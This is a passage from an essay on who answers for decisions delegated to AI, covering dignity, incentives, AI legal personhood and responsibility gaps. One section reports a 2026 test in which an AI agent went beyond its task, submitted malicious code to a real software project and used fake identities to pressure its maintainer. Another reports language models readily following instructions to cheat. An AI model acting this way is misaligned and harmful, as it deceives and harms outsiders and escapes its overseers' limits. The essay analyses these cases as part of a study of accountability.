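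Susienka thinks that delegating decisions also harms the people who delegate them. Judges who have to impose a harsh sentence themselves are more likely to ask whether the law that requires it is a good one. If software handles the cases, they may never ask. Following the philosopher John Dewey, Susienka worries that citizens who let AI work out their preferences and act for them would similarly lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. The paper offers no measurements to support this prediction. The strength of the argument also depends on how many decisions a society delegates, since a judge who delegates parking fines still has plenty of opportunities to reflect on the law.

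Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should decide which ones. The most likely candidates are decisions about liberty, health and relationships.

The best objection is that many human decision-makers do not feel the moral weight of their decisions now. A judge who hears forty cases in a morning hardly looks up, and a doctor at the end of a night shift may treat the patient as a set of test results. If software replaces someone like that, the person affected loses no respect, because they were getting none. They may gain some, because being wrongly imprisoned by a human insults a person's dignity more than being correctly released by a machine.

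A supporter of the argument can reply that a hurried judge is failing in a duty, and that the defendant can complain about this failure. The defendant can demand that the judge slow down, and the public can pay for more judges. Once software decides, there is no one whose attention the defendant can demand. This reply seems right, but it makes the argument depend on judges having enough time. A right to a human decision is worth much less if the human has ninety seconds to make it, and if a government grants the right without paying for judges' time, defendants will mostly get a judge's signature on a decision the judge has barely considered.

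Susienka discusses the compromise in which software proposes and a person approves. People in that position may be reluctant to overrule the software. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that they could become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control. The person who approved the decision might therefore be penalized for it without having borne its moral weight.

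Another objection is that some people would prefer an AI judge. Someone from a group that courts have treated unfairly for generations may not want recognition from another human judge. Susienka accepts this and would let such people choose an AI judge. The right to a human decision then works like the right to a jury in countries where defendants can waive it. Susienka also concedes that a society might reasonably decide that AI is the best option overall in some cases, as long as it admits what it is giving up. The argument therefore identifies a real loss from delegation but doesn't show that the loss always outweighs the benefits.

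### The argument from incentives

The remaining argument is about incentives and needs no theory of conscience or dignity. People who gain from delegating a decision to AI often do not suffer the harm when it goes wrong, and people take less care to prevent harms that fall on others. The AI will not reliably make up for the missing care. So those who gain from delegating must answer for the results, with consequences serious enough to make taking care worthwhile for them.

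Suppose checking each refusal costs the bank 4 and lowers the chance of a wrong refusal from 10% to 2%. If a wrong refusal costs the applicant 100, each check prevents an expected loss of 0.08 × 100 = 8. But the bank pays for the check and the applicant gets the benefit, so a bank that considers only its own finances will not check. If the bank has to bear a share *s* of the applicant's loss, checking saves it money when 8*s* is greater than 4, that is, when it bears more than half the loss. An obligation to explain refusals, with no consequences for a bad explanation, might cost the bank too little to change its behavior.

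*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how people behave when they delegate to machines. It reports 13 experiments across four studies. In the first study, 597 participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and were paid according to the numbers reported, from one US cent for a one to six cents for a six. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

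| Method of reporting | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll personally | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Example data | Chose one of three datasets to train the machine, showing honest reports, some cheating or constant sixes | About 50% |
| A goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

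A second study with 801 participants let people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how bad people feel about cheating. Someone who writes a rule to report every one as a six cannot avoid knowing that it is a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can let the machine misreport without ever putting the lie into words. Honesty also fell in the group that wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. This suggests that delegating to a machine can weaken honesty even when the instruction is plain.

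Later studies had participants write instructions in ordinary language, as a bank's manager would to an AI agent. In the die-roll task, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and such instructions were not significantly more common for machines than for human agents. When the instructions asked for full cheating, human agents followed them only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Machines followed them about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and about 60% in a task where cheating meant under-reporting income to reduce a tax that went to the Red Cross.

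The researchers also tried adding warnings to the instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed directly after the participant's own instructions. Such bans are hard to rely on in practice because someone has to foresee each kind of cheating and write a ban for it. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are several generations old, so the compliance rates may not hold for current models.

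For the argument from incentives, the compliance result may matter more than the honesty rates. A manager who wants something dishonest from human staff has to find staff who will do it, and many will refuse. If AI agents refuse less often, the manager's own reasons for restraint matter more. But the experiments support the argument only indirectly, because they compared ways of giving instructions, and no group had to justify its reports or was penalized for dishonest ones. They also measured cheating for a few cents, whereas most harm from delegation probably comes from carelessness. A direct test would be to tell half the participants that they would have to explain the machine's reports afterwards, and see whether fewer of them turned the dial towards profit.

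The best objection is that penalizing humans cannot prevent what they do not control. Arbel and colleagues expect AI agents to act more independently and with less supervision, making countless decisions that no person reviews. An agent that can advance its goals through harmful conduct may do so without telling anyone. If the principal could not have foreseen that conduct, a later penalty cannot prevent it, and the threat of a penalty may only discourage people from using agents that do more good than harm.

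The principal still controls some things, however. A welfare agency cannot predict every claim its agent will close, but it can limit how many the agent closes in a day, keep a record of each one and decide not to use the agent on claims that pay someone's rent. Answering for results gives the agency a reason to take these precautions. The objection does show that this incentive works only as far as the principal is able to act, and that penalties should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm. Penalising the agency will not fix a fault that only the developer could have fixed.

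Reputation can create some of the same incentive, as Masley's Waymo example suggests, but it works best when harm is easy to see. When a robotaxi runs over a cat, people can tell which company is responsible because its name is on the car. A mistaken refusal is harder to notice, and even the shopkeeper may never learn of the mistake.

### When the machine is better

The strongest objection to all four arguments is that requiring a human to decide will cause deaths wherever a machine decides better. If software misses fewer tumours than doctors do, some patients will die because of a rule that keeps doctors in charge, and their families would take little comfort from knowing that a person bore moral responsibility.

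Driving is the usual example. A columnist for the news site Semafor called Waymo's cars "astonishingly good at driving compared to humans" and thought people would have been much less angry if a human driver had killed the cat. This is one writer's opinion, and Masley's estimate concerns animals, so neither shows how many human lives robotaxis save. But the objection only requires that machines be safer than humans at some tasks where lives are at stake. If self-driving cars are safer and public anger keeps them off the road, people will die in crashes that the cars would have avoided.

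The strength of the objection depends on the human's role. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans to read, and software alone misreads 200 of them while doctors alone misread 500. Requiring doctors to decide without the software would then add 300 errors. Suppose instead that doctors review the software's readings, catching 30% of its 200 errors but wrongly overruling 1% of its 9,800 correct readings. They remove 60 errors and add 98, for a total of 238, which is still more than the software makes alone. At that catch rate, their review would reduce errors only if they wrongly overruled fewer than about 0.6% of the correct readings.

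If the rule requires only that the hospital's managers answer for the readings, the number of errors stays at 200. The managers can let the software work alone and still explain to patients why they chose it, how they tested it and what they will do about a missed tumour. The objection is therefore a strong one against a general requirement that humans make the decisions, but it hardly applies to a requirement that they answer for them.

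Making managers answer for the decision could still lead to more deaths. If they expect trouble over the software's 200 errors, they might keep relying on the doctors, whose 500 errors look like ordinary medicine. The remedy is to make managers answer for that choice too. A hospital that rejects a safer method owes its patients an explanation just as much as one that adopts a dangerous method.

The objection also assumes that people can tell which decisions are better. For scans they usually can, because a biopsy or a later scan shows who was right. Prison sentences have no comparable test. Measuring whether a released prisoner reoffends does not settle how much punishment the person deserved or how much mercy to show. In such cases, supporters of the arguments from judgement and dignity can fairly reply that nobody has shown the machine to be better, only more consistent or better at predicting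 one outcome.

### Answering for a decision one did not make

In many uses of AI, the people who answer for a decision will not have made it. The bank's head of credit never sees the refusals, and the hospital's managers never see the scans. The four arguments differ greatly in how well they hold in such cases.

The argument from incentives still holds in full, because it concerns the people who choose to delegate and profit from doing so, and they can take precautions long before any particular decision. The argument from sanction still holds in its weaker form, which requires only an accountable human behind the machine. The IBM line's conclusion does not hold, because it would rule out letting the computer decide even when people are ready to answer for what it does.

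The argument from judgement mostly fails here. If a person must exercise conscience at the moment of decision, a manager who does so six months later is too late. A defender can still argue, at most, that humans should use moral judgement in deciding which cases to delegate and what counts as a good outcome. That would be enough for stock orders and perhaps for small loans, where a general policy can settle most of the moral questions, but not for a parole decision, which depends on facts about one person that no policy anticipates.

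The argument from dignity holds only in part. Susienka objects to people who report an AI's conclusion "without taking it up and endorsing it as our own", so the objection does not apply to people who do take it up and endorse it. If a doctor considers whether a software-generated treatment plan suits the patient, adopts it and tells the patient why, the doctor has taken responsibility for the decision. The bank's head of credit cannot do the same for ten thousand refusals. The bank can still give the shopkeeper reasons, a correction and compensation, which may be all the shopkeeper is owed when the decision is about a loan. But a defendant facing ten years in prison is owed a judge who has considered the case before the sentence begins.

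## AI as a tool that serves people, and the proposal to make it a legal person

A bank's managers can be held responsible for ten thousand loan refusals they never saw, partly because most people regard the loan software as the bank's tool. People who hold this view often add that tools should serve people. Calling AI "a tool that serves people" mixes claims about what AI is, whom it should benefit and who is responsible for what it does.

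The instrument claim is that an AI system is a thing people make and use for their own purposes, not a person. The benefit claim is that AI should be good for people. The answerability claim is that people must answer for its effects. Any of these can be true when the others are false. A landmine is an instrument, but it harms whoever steps on it. Unlike a white stick, a guide dog has a life of its own, but its owner must still answer for it if it bites someone. The bank's loan model is an instrument that serves the bank, and it may or may not serve the shopkeeper. Calling AI a tool therefore does not settle whom it should serve, and anyone who wants it to serve people has to say which people.

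### How the tool view developed

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he warned that people who hand their responsibility to a machine abandon it and will later suffer the consequences. He thought the same of armies and corporations, which he called machines of flesh and blood. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he raised a problem for the view of machines as tools. He argued that people want a mechanical helper to be both intelligent and obedient, as slave owners wanted their slaves to be, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible. He added that a machine may act too fast for anyone to intervene, so its makers should be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want.

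Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he concluded that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", even if a computer could produce an answer. This is close to the ban in n. 198 of Leo XIV's encyclical. Weizenbaum also called the belief that technology is inevitable "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because people who think nobody could have stopped a system don't feel responsible for it.

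In 2010 two British research councils brought together specialists in robotics, law, the arts and social science, who wrote five Principles of Robotics. The principles give duties to the people who design, sell and use robots, rather than to the robots themselves as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws did, on the ground that "humans, not robots, are responsible agents". Under the principles, robots are products that must be safe and should not be designed to deceive vulnerable users, and it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. The group suggested a register like the one for cars, or an online licence naming the manufacturer and the person who acquired the robot. A similar record for loan software could help the shopkeeper find out who is legally responsible for it.

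Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who took part in that meeting, defended the instrument claim in a chapter called *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She argued that people own robots and decide, directly or indirectly, what goals they have and how they behave. Treating a robot as a person therefore shifts responsibility away from the people who made these choices and diverts time and concern that other people need. Bryson used "slave" to mean an owned servant that is not a person, but later regretted the word because readers could not separate it from the history of human slavery.

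The history also raises an objection to Bryson's argument, because slave owners denied that the people they owned were fully persons. Bryson can reply that enslaved people were persons whatever anyone said about them, while engineers can choose what to build, and Bryson thinks they should avoid building robots to which people would owe anything. This reply works only if engineers can tell when they have built such a robot.

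Pope Leo XIV (2026) has since put the tool view in religious terms. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address of 30 October to a meeting organised by the Vatican's academy for bioethics, he said that machines are instruments and not persons. Quoting his own encyclical, he explained that they have no experiences and no body, and do not know from the inside what love, work or responsibility mean. He said the decisive question about AI is what it should serve, and that its gains should go especially to those who most need them. He objected to proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personality, saying that this could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity".

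The address is a little less strict than the encyclical about delegation. Leo said that some decisions must never be delegated, but then required that decisions about life, liberty and the use of force remain under effective, informed and responsible human control. A judge who uses software to prepare a sentence, but understands and controls the result, might meet that requirement.

### Objections to calling AI a tool

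The Vatican's encyclical calls machines instruments, but in nn. 92 and 104 it rejects the claim that AI is neutral, which people often make about a tool to excuse its maker. It does so because the design of a system matters as well as its use. An instrument can have somebody's priorities built into it. For example, if a bank favoured certain postcodes for thirty years and a developer trains the loan model on its records, the model may refuse good applicants from other postcodes even when every loan officer acts in good faith.

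Defenders of the tool view can drop the claim that AI is neutral and keep the rest. If the developer's choices shaped the loan refusals, the developer is also responsible, and everyone who was already responsible still is. The objection does more damage to the simple claim that AI serves people as long as they use it well, because the loan officer cannot use a biased model well and probably cannot tell that it is biased.

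Another objection to treating AI as a tool is that an AI agent may take steps its principal would never have thought of. Wiener had already seen that a clever enough machine will not be perfectly obedient. A hammer, by contrast, does nothing until someone swings it, and a carpenter is responsible for a smashed thumb because the carpenter controlled the hammer at that moment.

People have long been held responsible for things that act by themselves. A farmer whose bull gets out and tramples a neighbour's garden cannot plead that the bull decided to do it. The farmer chose to keep a bull, knew that bulls are unpredictable, and could have mended the fence. *AI acceleration* (2026), a reader's letter in The Irish Times, protested that large language models are machines and not "some sort of disobedient animal that might go rogue". That may be right, but comparing an AI agent to an animal would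 not excuse anyone, because the owner of a disobedient animal has to pay for the damage it does.

So the answerability claim would still hold even if the instrument claim turned out to be false, or at least badly misleading. The comparison with the bull is imperfect, though, because farmers have a good idea of what bulls do, and a fence that held yesterday will usually hold today. A welfare agency may have no idea which routes its agent will find, and the limits that worked on last year's model may not work on this year's.

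A further objection is that an AI system might have moral status, meaning that what happens to it matters for its own sake. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models do. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights, so it is a mistake even to ask whether a chatbot deserves them. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, do not rule out artificial consciousness, though they think present neural networks are unlikely to have it. They add that even a conscious system might lack the kind of consciousness that human-like rights require. Those rights belong to a single subject whose experiences continue over time, and such a subject is hard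 to find in a system that works as a swarm.

Whether an AI system has moral status is a separate question from who is responsible for what it does. A newborn baby has moral status but is not responsible for its actions. If AI systems can suffer, their developers and deployers have additional duties towards them. To share responsibility, a system would have to be a moral agent, able to understand reasons and act on them. Even then, its responsibility would not necessarily reduce anyone else's, just as an employee's guilt for falsifying accounts does not halve the guilt of the manager who ordered it.

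Moral status could still affect responsibility indirectly. Masley's point that engineers can freely rewrite a faulty machine assumes that rewriting the machine does not wrong it. If it did, the owners would have fewer acceptable ways to correct the machine, and therefore less control over it. This is a good reason to hesitate before building such a system, but it does not excuse someone who builds one anyway.

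### The proposal for electronic persons

A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Most companies are legal persons. Hoel and Aguirre distinguish natural persons, who have rights because of what they are, from juristic persons, to which the law gives some of the same rights for convenience. An AI system could therefore become a juristic person even if it felt nothing. Lawyers traditionally credit the idea of the *persona ficta*, or fictional person, to a 1250 commentary by Pope Innocent IV, who used it to explain how a monastery could have rights without having a soul.

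In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of paying for damage by robots. These included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and a long-term plan to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied the same year in *Of, for, and by the People*. They accept that lawmakers could do this, since legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that the law can grant in part. But they think it would not benefit the people the law already exists to protect, because humans could use electronic persons to escape liability, and anyone whose rights an electronic person violated would have no good way to hold it to account.

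One precedent is the International Tin Council, which governments set up as a separate legal person to steady the price of tin. When it ran out of money in 1985, it owed hundreds of millions of pounds. English courts ruled that its member governments did not have to pay, so the creditors were left with claims against an organisation that could not meet them.

A bank could produce the same result deliberately. Suppose it registers its loan model as an electronic person with 50,000 euros of capital, and the model's wrongful refusals then cost applicants 2 million euros. The applicants can recover only the 50,000 euros, so the bank bears 2.5% of the harm. In the earlier example of a bank deciding whether to check its refusals, checking paid for itself only if the bank bore more than half of the harm. The Pro-Human AI Declaration would forbid this kind of "liability shield".

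A supporter of electronic persons could require them to hold more capital, or insurance that covers the whole loss. That would protect the applicants, but insurance does not require an electronic person, since cars are insured without being legal persons. The Parliament itself later dropped the idea. In an October 2020 resolution, it called for new liability rules to start from the position that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience, and that "their sole task is to serve humanity".

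Many critics cite the company as a reason to reject the proposal. Birhane and colleagues think robot rights would resemble corporate rights more than human rights, and would mainly strengthen those who already have economic power. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) likewise treats corporate personhood as a fiction that the rich have used to gain privileges and avoid accountability. But companies also have benefits. Limited liability, for example, lets people invest in a bakery without risking their homes. To justify electronic persons in the same way, a supporter would have to name a benefit that an ordinary company that owns an AI system cannot provide.

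### When nobody owns the machine

An ordinary company does not help in one case. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* gives the example of an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harms someone years later, that person has nobody to sue.

The paper, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, borrows a solution from maritime law. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. Nobody has to believe that the ship is conscious. In the same way, a court could seize an agent's money or order its software stopped. On this view, personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can grant separately, so an agent could be sued without having a vote or any claim to welfare.

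This is a better argument than the one for electronic persons in general, because it applies only where the search for a human has failed. But the ship is a weaker model than it seems, because a ship is valuable and cannot leave once the port authorities hold it, whereas an agent may have an empty account and a copy of itself in another country. Arresting a ship also puts pressure on its hidden owner, who loses the ship by staying away, but a truly ownerless agent has nobody behind it to pressure. Liability might get the injured person some money, but no explanation from anyone.

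Courts may not need to call the agent a person to seize its money. American courts regularly hear cases in which the named defendant is a sum of cash that the government wants to confiscate, and no one concludes that the cash is a legal person. A pragmatist could answer that the power to seize an agent's money is the limited status in question, whatever lawyers call it. The disagreement is then largely about the word "person", which still matters if using it makes it easier to grant agents rights later, as Hoel and Aguirre fear.

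The more serious danger is that a rule for ownerless agents would reward people for becoming impossible to find. Hoel and Aguirre would rather prevent agents from becoming ownerless, and recommend that natural persons control AI systems, that someone register each system, and that its decisions be readable in court. The British group had asked for something similar in 2010. Some agents will still go unregistered, so a power to seize their funds seems useful, provided it never replaces a claim against a human the court can identify.

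American states are moving in different directions. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four that explicitly prohibit AI personhood; Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have all passed such laws. They also report that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run entirely by itself. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects some form of legal recognition for AI eventually, because American law develops by analogy and the rights of business corporations are an obvious precedent.

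*Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported in September that state representative Adrielle Camuel had proposed a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and to stop anyone from using AI as a shield from criminal liability. The part about shields would do more for victims. If a shopkeeper were harmed by a bank's AI, a ban on personhood alone would make it clear that there is no point in suing the software, but not whether the bank or the developer should pay.

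### The July 2026 test

In July 2026 an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real, public software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent's task was to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. The agent submitted malicious code to the project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm to anyone.

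Press accounts assigned the blame differently. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reported under a subheading that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models "went rogue". The headline of Arghire (2026), *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, also presented the model as the wrongdoer. Cyber Daily gave more space to the testers' mistakes, such as setting up tasks incorrectly and believing that nobody needed to tell the models not to deceive people.

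*Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026), an Irish Times column about AI agents in general, supports the testers' critics. It argues that agents act within parameters set by people, who must set them correctly, and that the industry tends to blame its models. A reader's letter to the same newspaper two days earlier, *Owners and designers of AI agents should be held accountable by law* (2026), uses the word "rogue" for agents but still says their creators must accept responsibility for them.

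There is a lot of evidence that the set-up was flawed. AISI admits that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt misled the agent into treating the task as impossible to solve within its scope. Nobody had told the agent not to deceive outsiders. No system monitored the test as it ran, so security staff did not notice the behaviour, which began on 25 July, until 28 July. They then stopped every run within an hour. AISI also says that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

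The set-up cannot be the whole explanation, however. In some runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside it. The models also behaved very differently in the same evaluation:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
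| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The percentages make the comparison look more precise than it is. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents used, and the faulty prompts may not have affected every model equally. A weaker model might also have stayed within bounds only because it could not find a way out. Still, if open internet access were enough to cause an attack, more of the models should have attacked.

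Later experiments support this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

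The claim that agents merely act within human parameters is therefore too simple, since nobody at AISI chose fake identities as a method. But saying "the model did it" identifies a cause of the attack without settling who must answer for it, and people contributed to that cause, because Anthropic trained the model. AISI controlled the internet connection, the prompts and the monitoring. It could have prevented the attack by restricting its network, which Anthropic could not do, even without understanding why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. Only Anthropic could have trained the model differently.

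Both organisations have accepted part of this. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm even when a model behaves unexpectedly, and it is also investigating how failures in the model's alignment contributed to the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines what the behaviour reveals about the company's own model, and notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI also says it intends to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently.

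If Mythos 5 had been an electronic person, the maintainer could have sued it. But it would have had no money unless someone had given it some, and AISI and Anthropic could each have said it was responsible. The maintainer also could not have expected a proper explanation from it, because the justifications it produced for its attacks were often unsound.

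## The responsibility gap: when no one seems to be at fault

AISI could have avoided some of the mistakes that helped make the July 2026 attack possible. Suppose instead that the testers had taken every precaution anyone could reasonably have thought of and the developer had trained the model with equal care, but the agent had attacked anyway and the maintainer had lost months of work. It seems that someone should answer for that loss, even though nobody did anything wrong.

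### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, named this problem and gave the argument that most later writers discuss. On his account, the manual for an ordinary machine tells users what it will do, and with that knowledge they take over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. Someone who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user expects that. A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this division, since no manual can describe behaviour the machine has not yet learned.

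In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts, including what it was likely to do.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot sufficiently predict or control some of what it does.
3. So neither its makers nor its users are responsible for those actions.
4. The machine cannot be responsible for them either.
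5. Yet someone ought to be responsible for some of the harm that results.
6. Therefore, for some harms, someone ought to be responsible but nobody is.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting and loses a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but could not have predicted this wait. The system learns by trial and error, so it has to make errors to improve, and a better programmer could not have removed them all. In another example, a robot dog that has learned to save battery power by galloping runs into a small child.

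Matthias describes programmers losing control in stages. They can read and correct explicit rules, but they can only test a neural network from outside, because nobody can tell from its connection strengths what it has learned. If the network keeps learning while in use, even the test results go out of date. Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, so it must find another way to deal with the responsibility gap.

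In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) drew the opposite conclusion about weapons and defended premise 4, on which Matthias says little. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Unless the programmers were negligent, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. We can blame a commander for stray artillery shells, because whoever orders the firing accepts that some will miss, but blaming the commander becomes less fair the more a weapon chooses its own targets. Blaming the machine makes sense only if we could punish it, which would require it to be able to suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death, so armies should not use these weapons.

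Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to be responsible for killing. This comparison partly works against his argument for a responsibility gap, because few people think that commanders who send children into battle avoid responsibility for what happens there. Sending them is itself a serious wrong, and the commanders' inability to control them makes it worse.

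### Several gaps under one name

People who disagree about whether there is a gap often have different kinds of responsibility in mind. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps, any of which could arise when the welfare agency's AI agent wrongly closes a claim.

| Gap | What is missing | At the welfare agency |
|---|---|---|
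| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame, because everyone has a legitimate excuse | Staff tested the agent properly and could not have predicted this error |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to others | The caseworker on the phone cannot tell the claimant why the payments stopped |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their actions to a public forum | Parliament asks how the agency decides claims, and only a private contractor's engineers know |
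| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | Managers looked only at how many claims the agent could process |

Moral accountability in this sense is close to what earlier sections called answerability. Matthias's argument is about culpability, and the other kinds of responsibility can remain when no one is culpable. Even if nobody deserves blame for closing the claim, the agency still owes the claimant an explanation and the missing payments.

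If the managers could have thought about harm to claimants and never did, they are at fault, so a gap in active responsibility beforehand often means there is no gap in culpability afterwards. Because the gaps have different causes, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that a single remedy will close them all. Software that explains its outputs would help the caseworker, but it would not make the managers care about anything besides speed.

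The philosopher John Danaher had already described another gap in 2016, the retribution gap. People who suffer a serious wrong want someone who deserves punishment to receive it. Punishing a robot satisfies nobody, and its makers may not deserve punishment. The public may then find a scapegoat, such as the caseworker who answered the phone. Compensation does not close this gap, because a claimant may get all the money back and still want somebody to suffer for the eviction. But if nobody deserves punishment, perhaps the gap should stay open, and people should give up the wish to punish rather than find someone to punish.

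### Whether the gap is real

Someone who drops a brick from a motorway bridge cannot predict which car it will hit, but they are still at fault because they knew what kind of harm was likely. Similarly, deploying an unpredictable system where it can hurt people may itself be the fault, however surprising the particular accident.

Matthias considers this reply, but only in footnotes. In one, he concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell. In another, he rejects statistical knowledge because knowing that 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their best does not guarantee that a given lift will. But responsibility rarely depends on a guarantee. A vaccine maker that knows one dose in 100,000 will cause a severe reaction cannot say who will have it, but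 still has to decide whether to sell the vaccine, what warning to give and whom to compensate. Premise 2 is therefore often true of particular actions but false of the kinds of harm they cause.

Someone who believes the gap exists can answer that responsibility for taking a risk differs from responsibility for the harm. If the manufacturer warned its customers and the risk was worth taking, the executive has lost money even though nobody did anything wrong. To be responsible for the harm, the makers and users must have been able to foresee what kind of harm might occur and roughly how bad it might be. Foreseeing that something might go wrong is not enough, because any machine might go wrong.

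By that standard, the gap should shrink as people gain experience. In 2004, a toy maker could fairly have said that nobody expected a robot dog to teach itself to gallop. A company that gives an AI agent open internet access in December 2026 cannot easily say that nobody had heard of agents doing harm online.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp went further in 2023 and argued that there are no responsibility gaps. Either nobody deserves blame for the harm, in which case nothing is missing, or the blame belongs to people who influenced the machine indirectly, such as its designers, its manufacturer or the regulators who approved it. They think the real problem is a *control gap*, which exists when a machine controls its own behaviour too poorly to keep the risk acceptable. If the lift strands people too often, it needs a better controller, which blaming someone will not provide. In *The AI Criminal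 Mastermind* (2026), Krook also traces the problem to lack of control, noting that an AI agent can depart from its user's instructions because of misalignment, an error or instructions planted by a third party, but concludes that an agent could commit a crime for which no one is responsible. Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

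Hindriks and Veluwenkamp seem right about blame. Their argument also explains why looking for someone to blame can be a distraction, since an agency may dismiss a caseworker and leave the AI agent running. But when they conclude that no one is to blame for a harm, the person harmed still needs an explanation and perhaps money, and someone has to provide them.

Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) also argues that technology creates no gap, because our practices of holding others responsible are flexible enough to include machines. For example, people can respond to a machine's bad conduct by correcting it. As with Masley's self-driving cars, such correction helps only in future cases.

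In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Königs argues that people who worry about gaps must say more precisely when they occur and show why they would be bad. The second demand challenges premise 5, and one of Matthias's own examples supports that challenge. A NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it down a hole in a sandstorm. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost through taxes or insurance. He does not find this troubling, and it is hard to see why it should become troubling when the vehicle steers itself.

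The difference must lie in who gets hurt and who benefits. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to take care, and that their victims are less likely to be compensated. These are good reasons to worry about the welfare agency, and they hardly apply to the Mars vehicle. But they support incentives and compensation, which can both exist without blame. People might also accept responsibility for harm that was not their fault, and *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* examines whether saying so would be enough.

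Danaher later argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), that some gaps are welcome. Suppose two patients need the last ventilator. Whichever one the doctor chooses, the other's family has a fair complaint, and the doctor may feel guilty for years. Letting a machine choose could spare the doctor that guilt, but the family of the patient who dies would have no one to tell them why, unless the hospital's managers explain how the machine makes its choices and why they decided to use it.

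Kiener (2024) accepts that AI poses a serious problem for responsibility but thinks "gap" is the wrong name for it. Kiener argues that many people are responsible for the harm AI causes, and calls this *responsibility abundance*. To the evicted claimant, this can feel much like a gap, because each responsible person can blame another.

### Many hands

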